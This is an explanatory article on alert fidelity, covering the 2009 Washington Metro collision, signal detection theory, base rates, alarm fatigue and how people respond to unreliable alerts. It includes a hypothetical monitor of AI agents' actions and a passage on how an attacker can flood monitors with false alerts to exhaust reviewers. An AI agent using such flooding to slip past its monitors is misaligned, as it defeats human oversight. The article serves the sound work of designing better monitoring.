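# Alert fidelity: how warnings from automated systems reach, or fail to reach, human supervisors

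## From machine warning to human action

Automated systems monitor trains, aircraft, chemical plants, hospital patients, computer networks and, more recently, AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The people who supervise these systems cannot look at everything the systems measure, so designers have the systems send an alert when something may need human attention. Industry, aviation and medicine usually call this an alarm. An alert may pass through sensors, software, communication channels and several people before someone with the authority to do so acts on it, and this sequence is its escalation path. Alert fidelity is the degree to which a dangerous event results in a timely, correctly understood warning to someone able to act on it. It depends on more than the sensor, since a correct alert may go unread, or its reader may mistake it for a routine fault.

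In a well-documented case of low alert fidelity, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station on June 22, 2009, killing nine people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a faulty track circuit (an electrical section of rail that detects trains) had failed to register almost every train for five days. The control centre's software would have issued an alert each time it recognised a false reading from that circuit. But the software issued about 8,000 such alerts a week across the network, and the ones from Fort Totten looked like all the others. Roughly 5,000 were for circuits that read "occupied" with no train nearby, and 3,000 were for circuits that read "vacant" when their neighbours implied a train.

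### The five stages of an escalation path

Escalation paths differ a good deal between a railway and a hospital ward, but most of them contain the same five stages.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A dangerous event | An alert | No sensor covers the event, or the software treats the reading as normal |
| Delivery | An alert | A message within a person's reach | A link breaks, an address is out of date, or a filter deletes the message |
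| Noticing | A message within reach | A person who knows of the message | The person is busy or absent, or has hundreds of other messages |
| Judgement | A message someone has noticed | A correct belief about the danger and its urgency | The reader takes a true warning for a false or trivial one |
| Action | A correct belief | A step that prevents or limits the harm | The reader lacks authority, does not know what to do, or acts too late |

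In Washington, the fault itself was detectable. A track circuit sends a signal through the rails, a train's wheels divert it, and the loss of the signal at the far end marks the section as occupied. At Fort Totten, a stray oscillation in the electronics imitated the signal, so the circuit could report the section as vacant with a train on it. The control centre's software compared each circuit with its neighbours and could recognise many such contradictions between them.

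Delivery was much weaker. The transit authority had classed these alerts as "minor", and the software acknowledged and deleted any minor alert that nobody had touched for 60 seconds. The circuit's symbol on the controllers' screens also went back to normal whenever the circuit seemed to work again. The NTSB concluded that so many alerts would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Even if a controller did notice an alert, it was unclear what response it required.

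Warnings could also reach managers through maintenance staff, but that separate route failed too. On June 17 a crew replaced a part of the circuit, saw the circuit flicker between "occupied" and "vacant", and reported the problem. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody acted on it before the crash. Maintenance managers worked from a list of incident tickets, and the work order never appeared there because it had no ticket. Another crew then tested the circuit at one end only, passed it, and did not tell the desk that it was still flickering. The authority's engineers had known since two near-collisions in 2005 that a circuit could pass a test at its ends and fail in the middle. They had issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle, but none of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about it.

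### Fidelity as a product

A warning has to get through every stage, so the chance that it leads to action is a product. Write E for a dangerous event, and D, V, N, J and A for success at detection, delivery, noticing, judgement and action. Then:

Alert fidelity = P(D | E) × P(V | E, D) × P(N | E, D, V) × P(J | E, D, V, N) × P(A | E, D, V, N, J)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the share of warnings that pass one stage, out of those that passed every earlier stage. Security engineers use a shorter version of the same idea. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides on protecting research reactors from sabotage, defines the probability of detection as the probability that a sensor raises an alert multiplied by the probability that someone assesses the alert correctly. By this definition, an intruder who trips a sensor is not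 detected until someone understands why it tripped.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five factors are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. Few managers would call any one of these a scandal. Yet

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.47

and more than half of the true warnings come to nothing. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, 950 produce an alert, 931 alerts arrive, people notice 745, understand 521 and act in 469 cases. A perfect detector would raise the total only to 0.49, whereas better judgement, at 0.90 instead of 0.70, would raise it to 0.60. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so money spent on an already good stage buys little. The standard is also severe: for five equal stages to deliver 95% of warnings between them, each has to work about 99% of the time.

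The formula is exact when its factors are conditional probabilities. But people often fill it with numbers measured separately, such as a detector's score from the laboratory and a judgement rate from a drill. Multiplying such averages assumes that the stages fail independently, which they often don't. For example, staff might notice 95% of warnings on calm days and 65% on chaotic ones, and judge 90% and 50% of those correctly. If dangerous events divide equally between the two kinds of day, the separate averages are still 0.80 and 0.70, and with the other factors unchanged the true overall fidelity is 0.49, close to the earlier figure. But fidelity is 0.72 on calm days and 0.27 on chaotic ones, and anyone planning for an emergency needs the lower number.

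Correlated failures do more damage when an organisation relies on backups. If two reviewers each overlook one warning in five for unrelated reasons, both will overlook the same warning only once in 25 times. If they overlook warnings for the same reason, the second reviewer may catch nothing the first missed. Train operators, controllers and technicians on the Washington Metro all had some chance to catch the failing circuit. The NTSB found that managers had given malfunctions in the train control system a low priority, and that this likely influenced how all three groups responded.

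Delay is the other complication, since a warning that passes every stage can still arrive too late. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical security, covers the probability of interrupting an intruder, which requires the response force to hear of the intrusion in time to respond. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a text from an international training course, counts detection, communication, assessment and deployment in the response time, as well as travel. The probabilities of passing each stage multiply, but the delays add up, and their total must be less than the time available before the harm occurs. At Fort Totten, the automatic system gave the rear train permission to accelerate at 4:57:20, and the collision had cut the power by 4:58:08. A warning about the stopped train itself would have had about 48 seconds to reach a driver, whereas warnings about the circuit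 had five days, so the circuit warnings are the ones worth examining.

### Signal detection theory

Most detectors reduce what they measure to a score, such as the density of smoke in a room or the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Dangerous events tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Burnt toast, for example, can produce more smoke than a smouldering cable. The designer chooses a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. Because of the overlap, the detector will miss some dangerous events, raise alerts for some harmless ones, or both, wherever the threshold is set.

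Signal detection theory describes this situation, and *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) applies it to the performance of alert systems. A dangerous event is a hit if it falls above the threshold and a miss if it falls below. A harmless event is a false alarm if it falls above the threshold and a correct rejection if it falls below. The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. On the plot, these rates are the areas of the right-hand and left-hand humps beyond the threshold.

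Two further quantities separate how good a detector is from how readily it raises an alert. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps in units of their spread. In the simplest model both humps are bell curves of equal width, and

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the humps:

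c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means the detector raises alerts readily. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people rate sentences, gives an example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The hit rate is 20/25, or 0.80, and the false alarm rate is 10/25, or 0.40, so d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095 and c = −0.29.

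If only the detector's threshold moves, the model determines how the two error rates change. The last row shows a better detector for comparison.

| Detector | Threshold | Hit rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.095 | High | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| d′ = 1.095 | Middle | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| d′ = 1.095 | Low | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| d′ = 3 | Chosen for the same hit rate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

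A lower threshold takes in more of both score distributions, so it reduces misses but increases false alarms. A higher threshold does the reverse. This trade-off remains even when real scores do not follow bell curves, though d′ then no longer fully describes the detector. To reduce both kinds of error, someone has to move the distributions further apart, with a better sensor or with evidence that the detector did not use before.

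The Metro had evidence of this kind. After the near-collisions of 2005, its engineers wrote a program that searched the stored data for circuits that turned "vacant" less than three seconds after the next circuit turned "occupied". Even a short train cannot clear a section that fast, so the pattern suggests that the circuit has stopped detecting a real train. The engineers recommended a monthly run over three hours of peak service, but a manager later testified that he could find no records of such runs. After the crash, engineers tested 96 circuits with possible events of this type and found an oscillation similar to the one at Fort Totten in 20 of them. That is only about one in five, but a crew can inspect 96 circuits, whereas nobody can investigate 8,000 alerts a week.

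Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, note that designers tend to set thresholds very low because a missed fire is far worse than a needless evacuation. This is sensible for the detection stage alone but may not be for the whole path, because the people who must notice and judge alerts also receive the extra false ones, which are numerous when real danger is rare. In the worked example, suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 0.95 to 0.99, but the extra alerts reduce noticing from 0.80 to 0.75. The product then falls from 0.47 to 0.46, so slightly fewer warnings lead to action even though detection has improved.

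### Noise that a better detector leaves in place

Noise is everything that competes with a true warning, including false alerts and the many correct alerts that hardly matter. About 100 of the Metro's roughly 3,000 track circuits produced most of the weekly 8,000 alerts, largely by flickering, which is a real fault. A circuit that wrongly reads "occupied" makes the control system hold trains back and delay passengers, while one that wrongly reads "vacant" may lead the system to send one train into another. The transit authority had classed both faults as minor because flickering circuits set off so many alerts of each kind. A more accurate fault detector would not have corrected this, because the faults still needed to be ranked by what they could lead to.

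People can also miss a warning because it looks like ordinary output, even when there aren't too many alerts. Trains that crossed the failing circuit lost their speed commands, so the driver's console dropped to 0 mph for a moment, then recovered as the train coasted onto the next section. The console also showed 0 mph whenever another train was close ahead, which happened often during rush hour. Investigators found no record of any driver reporting the problem at that spot in five days. The driver of the train that was struck also took the zero as a sign of traffic ahead, and the NTSB thought he had no reason to suspect anything else.

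Filtering out false readings can also remove real information. Flickering circuits made the Metro's software display trains that did not exist, and the software removed more than 1,000 of these "ghost trains" a week. Under one rule, it removed a displayed train without an alert if every circuit under the train read "vacant" for 30 seconds. The same rule would remove a real train standing entirely within a failed circuit.

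## Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

A hit rate and a false alarm rate describe a detector, but a reviewer who opens an alert needs to know the detector's precision, which is the chance that the alert is true. Precision depends on how common danger is as well as on how good the detector is, so even an excellent detector can have very low precision when danger is rare.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

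Suppose a system handles N events, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f. Of these events, N × b are dangerous, and the detector raises an alert for a share h of them, which makes N × b × h true alerts. The other N × (1 − b) events are harmless, and a share f of them trigger false alerts. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels, leaving

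Precision = (b × h) / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The ratio of true alerts to false ones is often easier to work with:

True alerts / false alerts = [b / (1 − b)] × [h / f]

Here b / (1 − b) is the odds that an event is dangerous before anyone has checked it, and an alert multiplies those odds by h / f.

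A hypothetical company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitoring program checks every action, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. This is a very good detector, with a d′ of about 4. Each day it raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones, so its precision (the share of alerts that are true) is 9.5 / 10,009.4, or just under 0.1%. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 500 hours a day.

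An action that triggers one of these alerts is about 95 times as likely to be harmful as an action picked at random. But because only one action in 100,000 is harmful, only about one in 1,050 of the actions that trigger an alert is harmful.

A better hit rate would hardly help. A perfect hit rate would add only half a true alert a day, raising precision from 0.095% to 0.100%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to 0.94%. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could raise only 9.5 false alerts a day, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 105,000. At the current hit rate, this would require a d′ of 5.9.

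The absence of an alert, on the other hand, looks extremely reliable. Of the roughly 990,000 actions a day that trigger no alert, only one every two days is harmful on average. But a monitor that never raised an alert would also be right about 99.999% of all actions, so overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a detector of rare events.

### Intrusions and collisions

The best-known version of this argument concerns intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for these systems, contrary to earlier thinking. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring how common something is when they estimate a probability. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty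 of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two alerts in three to be true. With a more realistic hit rate of 0.7, the precision drops only from 66% to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2% even with a perfect hit rate.

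In the 2% case, the installation produces about 100 false alerts a day from 100,000 events, with ten log records counted as one event. A dedicated person could perhaps investigate them all, but Axelsson thought nobody would bother. His installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties, and he suspected that people lose faith in a system well before half of its alerts are false. He based that suspicion on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

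Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag any unusual behaviour, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for the marks of known attacks, came close to meeting his requirement. But in the largest test, signature detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. He also could not obtain the data to check whether the harmless traffic was realistic. He concluded that the results proved neither success nor failure.

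When precision is low, someone still has to decide what to do with each alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes waiting-time policies, which govern how long to wait before responding.

Researchers on warning systems reached the same conclusion about precision a few years before Axelsson. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the argument to cars. By then engineers had cheap, reliable radar and accurate algorithms for rear-end collisions. But drivers are so rarely about to crash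 that only a small proportion of warnings would precede a real collision, even with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Drivers are also less able than security officers to cope with this, because they have only seconds to decide whether a warning is true.

### The threshold that costs least

If false alerts are so numerous, the obvious remedy is a higher threshold. How high depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an event is dangerous, given its score. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a dangerous event. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alert. The detector should therefore raise an alert when p × C_miss is the larger of the two. Substituting Bayes' rule for p gives the condition

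L > [(1 − b) / b] × [C_false / C_miss]

where L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common that score is among dangerous events than among harmless ones. A low base rate pushes the threshold up, and a high cost of misses pushes it down. In the bell-curve model, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d′.

For the million-action example, (1 − b) / b is about 100,000. The table gives the best threshold for the same monitor under three assumptions about costs.

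| Cost of one miss, in false alerts | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 9.2 | 5,200 | 0.18% |
| 26,000 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 0.080 | 9.95 | 80,000 | 0.012% |

The middle row is the original monitor. If three minutes of a reviewer's time cost $3, its threshold is right for harmful actions that do about $78,000 of damage each. A designer who estimates the damage at $3 million per action should choose the bottom row, which catches roughly one more harmful action every two days but produces 70,000 more false alerts a day. By the formula, the extra reviewing costs $210,000 a day and prevents about $1.3 million a day in damage.

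*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that manufacturers of medical equipment and designers of air traffic control equipment deliberately set their alarms to be very sensitive. They do so because they presume that false alerts do less damage than misses. The review advises caution about this, because many studies have found that false alerts erode trust more than misses do.

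The formula leaves out this erosion. It counts three minutes for each false alert and assumes that reviewers will recognise every true one, however many false ones they read. If reviewers act on 80% of true alerts at the original threshold but only 76% at the lowest one, where they have eight times as many alerts to read, the gain in detection disappears, and the company still pays for 3,500 extra hours of reviewing a day. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alert system may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

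False alerts can also cause the harm that the system is meant to prevent. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, give an invented example in which a city bus meets 10 real threats to pedestrians and 100 harmless situations every 100 miles. The driver hits a pedestrian in 0.1% of cases after a true warning, 10% after a missed threat and 1% after a false warning, and each collision costs $2 million. A strict warning threshold, with two misses and two false warnings, has an expected cost of $456,000. A middle one, with one miss and three false warnings, has an expected cost of $278,000. A loose one almost eliminates misses but gives 20 false warnings, which raises the expected cost to $439,800.

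In this example, one situation in 11 is a real threat. If threats were rarer, a much larger share of warnings would be false. Nadler and colleagues also warn that the collision probabilities will change as drivers adapt to the mix of warnings, which makes the best threshold hard to find in practice.

For moving vehicles, the alert threshold depends partly on timing. Jones and Hansman (2007) explain in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves the driver less time to act.

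### Many reasonable detectors

So far the calculation has assumed a single monitor, but most organisations run many. Suppose the company replaces its monitor with 20 specialised ones, each covering a different kind of harm and each with a false alarm rate of 0.001, a tenth of the original. The engineer in charge of any one of them sees about 1,000 false alerts a day and can reasonably call it an improvement. Together the 20 monitors raise about 20,000, twice as many as before. The number of true alerts hardly changes, since the monitors divide the same 10 harmful actions between them. Each monitor would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 2,000 to bring the total back to 10,000.

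If several monitors tend to misfire on the same actions, there are fewer separate cases to investigate. Reviewers benefit from this only if the software groups the alerts.

Aircraft makers added alerts in this way for decades. According to Ruskin and colleagues, the Boeing 707 had about 188 possible alerts and the later 747 about 455, while the number on Douglas aircraft rose from 172 on the DC-8 to 418 on the DC-10. They also cite a study of 25 consecutive heart operations in which the equipment sounded 8,975 alarms, an average of 359 per operation, or about 1.2 a minute.

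Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, may have hundreds or thousands of detection rules. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) conclude that Axelsson's constraint is still a main cause of alert fatigue more than two decades later. They cite measurements from one large centre, where analysts could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, to true attacks. That is roughly a tenth of the precision in the million-action example. However, this is only one site, and the true share would be higher if analysts failed to recognise some of the attacks behind the alerts.

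### Unknown base rates and uneven days

Axelsson called the base rate he used subjective, and most organisations don't know theirs any better. They could measure it by checking a random sample of events, including those that triggered no alert, but the sample would have to be large. If 10 events in a million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of containing even one.

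The hit rate is hard to measure for the same reason. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an AI model that grades the work of coding agents. A sample of 100 items, in the proportions found in real use, contains 95 routine items, 3 borderline ones and 2 defects. If the grader misses one of the two defects, its measured hit rate falls by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 items of each kind gives a steadier estimate, but someone then has to reweight the results to match real use. The hit rate is even harder to measure in the million-action example, where harmful actions are only 1/2,000 as common as defects are here.

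The false alarm rate is easier to estimate because harmless events are plentiful, but the rates that matter here are tiny. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless events without a false alert.

This uncertainty affects the exact precision more than the conclusion that most alerts are false. If there are 100 harmful actions a day, ten times the company's estimate, precision is still below 1%. If there are 1,000, a hundred times the estimate, more than nine in ten alerts are false.

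Clustering makes more difference, because harmful events often arrive together. Suppose the company's agents take no harmful actions on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is still 10 a day and overall precision is still 0.095%, but daily precision is zero for the first 99 days and nearly 9% on the last. Reviewers would see about a million false alerts in a row before reaching the day when roughly one alert in eleven is true.

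Clusters can also make detection easier. If an attack consists of 10 separate actions and the monitor catches each with a probability of only 0.3, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, provided the misses are independent. The company could then set a much higher threshold and get far fewer false alerts. For this reason, Axelsson wanted future work to decide what a detector should count as one event. The choice also affects how to interpret a false alarm rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10 false alerts a day if the installation counts single log records, but only one if it counts groups of ten.

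### What counts as false

Precision also depends on who decides that an alert was false. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has correctly detected smoke, but people in the house call this a false alarm because they think of the device as a fire detector. The Washington Metro's alerts for flickering circuits similarly identified real faults that did not indicate danger.

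Ruskin and colleagues cite research that classed 81–87% of air traffic control conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, as nuisance or unnecessary. But many of these alerts concerned aircraft that really were converging. When controllers responded to a conflict, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. Counting an alert as true when the controller has already responded would raise the measured precision without making the alert more useful.

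Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a situation that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. Nadler and colleagues count unnecessary alarms as hits, partly because drivers understand what caused them. That may be sensible for studying trust, but it would make a system that gives mostly unnecessary alarms look precise. Two precision figures are comparable only if the people who produced them labelled unnecessary alarms the same way.

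### Attackers

An attacker can change both the base rate and the false alarm rate, which are fixed inputs in Bayes' rule. Someone who knows the company's detection rules could trigger another 10,000 alerts with harmless actions, halving the precision whenever they chose. They could also wait until false alerts have worn the reviewers down and they start to ignore most alerts. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

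This also happens with simple technology. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that burglars facing ordinary electronic alarms should break in during normal working hours, because guards who hear false alarms all day are less likely to respond.

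## How people respond to unreliable alerts

Axelsson's guards show the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alerts respond to later ones more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists have reproduced the effect in the laboratory many times, but its strength depends heavily on whether people can check an alert and on what else they have to do.

### Answering some alerts and ignoring others

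The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one series of experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave them three warnings over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any time before the shock, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz examined fear and protective behaviour separately because a false alarm might weaken one and not the other. Outside the laboratory, too, an operator may still follow the procedure for an alert that no longer startles them.

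Most supervisors face alerts that are more frequent and less frightening than this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none. The alarms also had three levels of urgency, signalled by colours and cockpit sounds. Bliss's doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reported that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

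Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If a share p of alerts is true and a person answers the same share at random, they make the right choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When a quarter of alerts are true, people who match their response rate to that precision, answering a random 25% of alerts, are right 0.0625 + 0.5625, or about 63%, of the time. Ignoring every alert would be right 75% of the time, but it is sensible only if a miss is about as bad as a false response. The rule for setting a detector's threshold applies to people too. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false response, they should answer every alert as long as precision is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose there are 100 alerts with a precision of 25%, and count the harm from one false response as one unit. Answering them all then leads to a loss of 75 units, while matching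 leads to a loss of about 206, nearly as much as the 250 from ignoring them all.

Average response rates can also hide large differences between people. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alert system assessed the quality of each container of product. The students could not check its assessments. The system's hit rate was always 0.8 and its false alarm rate 0.4, but the experimenters varied the share of bad containers between groups, so the alerts had a precision of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alerts at the lowest precision and almost all of them at the two highest.

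These averages look like probability matching, but few individuals behaved that way. Of the 35 students whose alerts had a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alerts, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. An organisation that knows only that its reviewers answer half of their alerts can't tell whether each reviewer answers half or whether half of the reviewers answer none.

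Manzey and colleagues found far more all-or-none responders than Bliss did. This may be because they told students exactly how often the system was right and paid them for correct decisions, which made the better strategy easier to see.

### Compliance and reliance

False alerts and misses may weaken different habits. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer separated compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none does. In his account, false alerts reduce compliance because people learn that an alert often means nothing. Misses reduce reliance because people who have seen the system stay silent during a fault start watching the gauges themselves.

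If Meyer is right, a designer who lowers the alert threshold gives up some compliance but preserves people's trust that no alert means no problem. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) questioned this with an experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system for failures. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alerts reduced both reliance and compliance and harmed overall performance more. A plausible explanation is that people notice false alerts more easily than misses, so false alerts lower their opinion of the whole system more.

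The evidence on this point is mixed. Manzey and colleagues list several studies that support Meyer, including *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, and others that support Dixon. Their own first experiment showed no sign that false alerts reduced reliance. Every student in the three groups with the lowest precision trusted the system's green lights, even though one group received far more false alerts than another. But the experiment could not cleanly separate the effect of false alerts from the effect of accurate green lights, because precision was lowest where bad containers were rarest, and a green light was also most likely to be correct there.

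People can react strongly to a small number of misses if they have time. In the second experiment, students could check the system's judgements against other data. When 98% of green lights were correct, they checked almost none of them, but when 93% were correct, they checked about 40%. In the fourth experiment, students also had another task to do, and the same drop in accuracy raised checking to only about 9%.

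Distrust can also make people give a task too much attention. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Wickens and others in which people controlled simulated drones with the help of an alert system that was 60% reliable and whose only errors were misses. Participants with the system looked at the task it covered more than those without an aid did, to the detriment of their other tasks, but still performed worse on it than the unaided group.

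### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier experiments and estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70% (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, called this an informal analysis and repeated it more rigorously with 12 studies. Their estimate was similar, at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold could be well below 70%.

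"Reliability" in these analyses means overall accuracy, which includes the times an aid correctly gives no alert. When danger is rare, it therefore indicates little about how accurate the alerts are. The monitor in the million-action example, with a reliability of about 99%, would be far above either crossover.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their criterion to the Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. The software passed comfortably when they gave it credit for a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, but without that credit it fell below even the bottom of the interval. They also looked for a crossover in precision, but found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid.

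The comparison also assumes that people could do the job without the aid. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which participants could see all the raw data themselves. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, nobody could read them all, so it is more useful to compare ways of choosing which actions people read.

Even where people can work alone, performance may not collapse at the crossover. Onnasch and colleagues gave 65 students three tasks in a flight simulation. Four groups had an alert system that caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of engine failures, and a fifth had none. All four aided groups monitored better than the unaided group. But the group with the weakest system had to give the gauges more attention, and its performance on another task suffered, which a count of detected failures alone would not have shown.

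### Complacency and automation bias

A system that is usually right creates the opposite problem, which is that people rely on it too much. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on two related errors. Complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically because other tasks also need attention. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight, so that people act on wrong advice or fail to act because no advice came. They found both errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone do not prevent them.

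Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) that shows complacency clearly. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand for three sessions of about 100 minutes each, while an automated system found and fixed failures on several other displays. The system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People monitored the displays less well, and caught fewer of the system's misses, when it was more reliable. Their monitoring did not improve with experience. Several other studies found that people adjust their monitoring quite well to a system's reliability, so complacency is not inevitable.

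A more reliable system can be the better choice even when its operator is complacent. Suppose one system catches 90 failures out of 100 and its attentive operator catches six of the other ten, while a second system catches 99 and its complacent operator misses the last one. The first pair misses four failures and the second misses one. Wickens and Dixon found that people and systems together generally performed better as the system became more reliable.

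However, the second pair loses its advantage if the last failure is the worst of the hundred, or if the system breaks down and its operator takes a long time to notice. An organisation will overestimate its protection if it assumes that its operator is as likely to catch a failure the system misses as one the system catches.

### Long watches and rare targets

People can miss signals even when there are no false alerts. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small regular steps, and had to report the rare jumps of twice the usual length. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four afterwards. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and still disagree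 about how much of it comes from a reduced ability to see signals and how much from a growing reluctance to report them.

People can also miss rare targets when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered computer images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before they report one.

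The low-prevalence effect applies to someone reading alerts, because the precision of the alerts is the prevalence of real danger in the reader's queue. At a precision of 0.1%, only one alert in a thousand deserves action, so real danger is ten times rarer than the tools were in the hardest condition that Wolfe and his colleagues tested. A miss rate of 30% would reduce the judgement factor in the fidelity formula to 0.70, even if reviewers opened every alert. That figure comes from searches for tools in pictures and may not hold for lines in a computer log, but the direction of the effect is worrying.

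Managers may confuse the cry-wolf effect, in which people don't open an alert or don't act on it, with the low-prevalence effect, in which they open it and look at it but don't see the problem. A rule that reviewers must open every alert addresses only the first. Records showing that they opened every alert would look reassuring even if they didn't act on some alerts or missed the problems in them.

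### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

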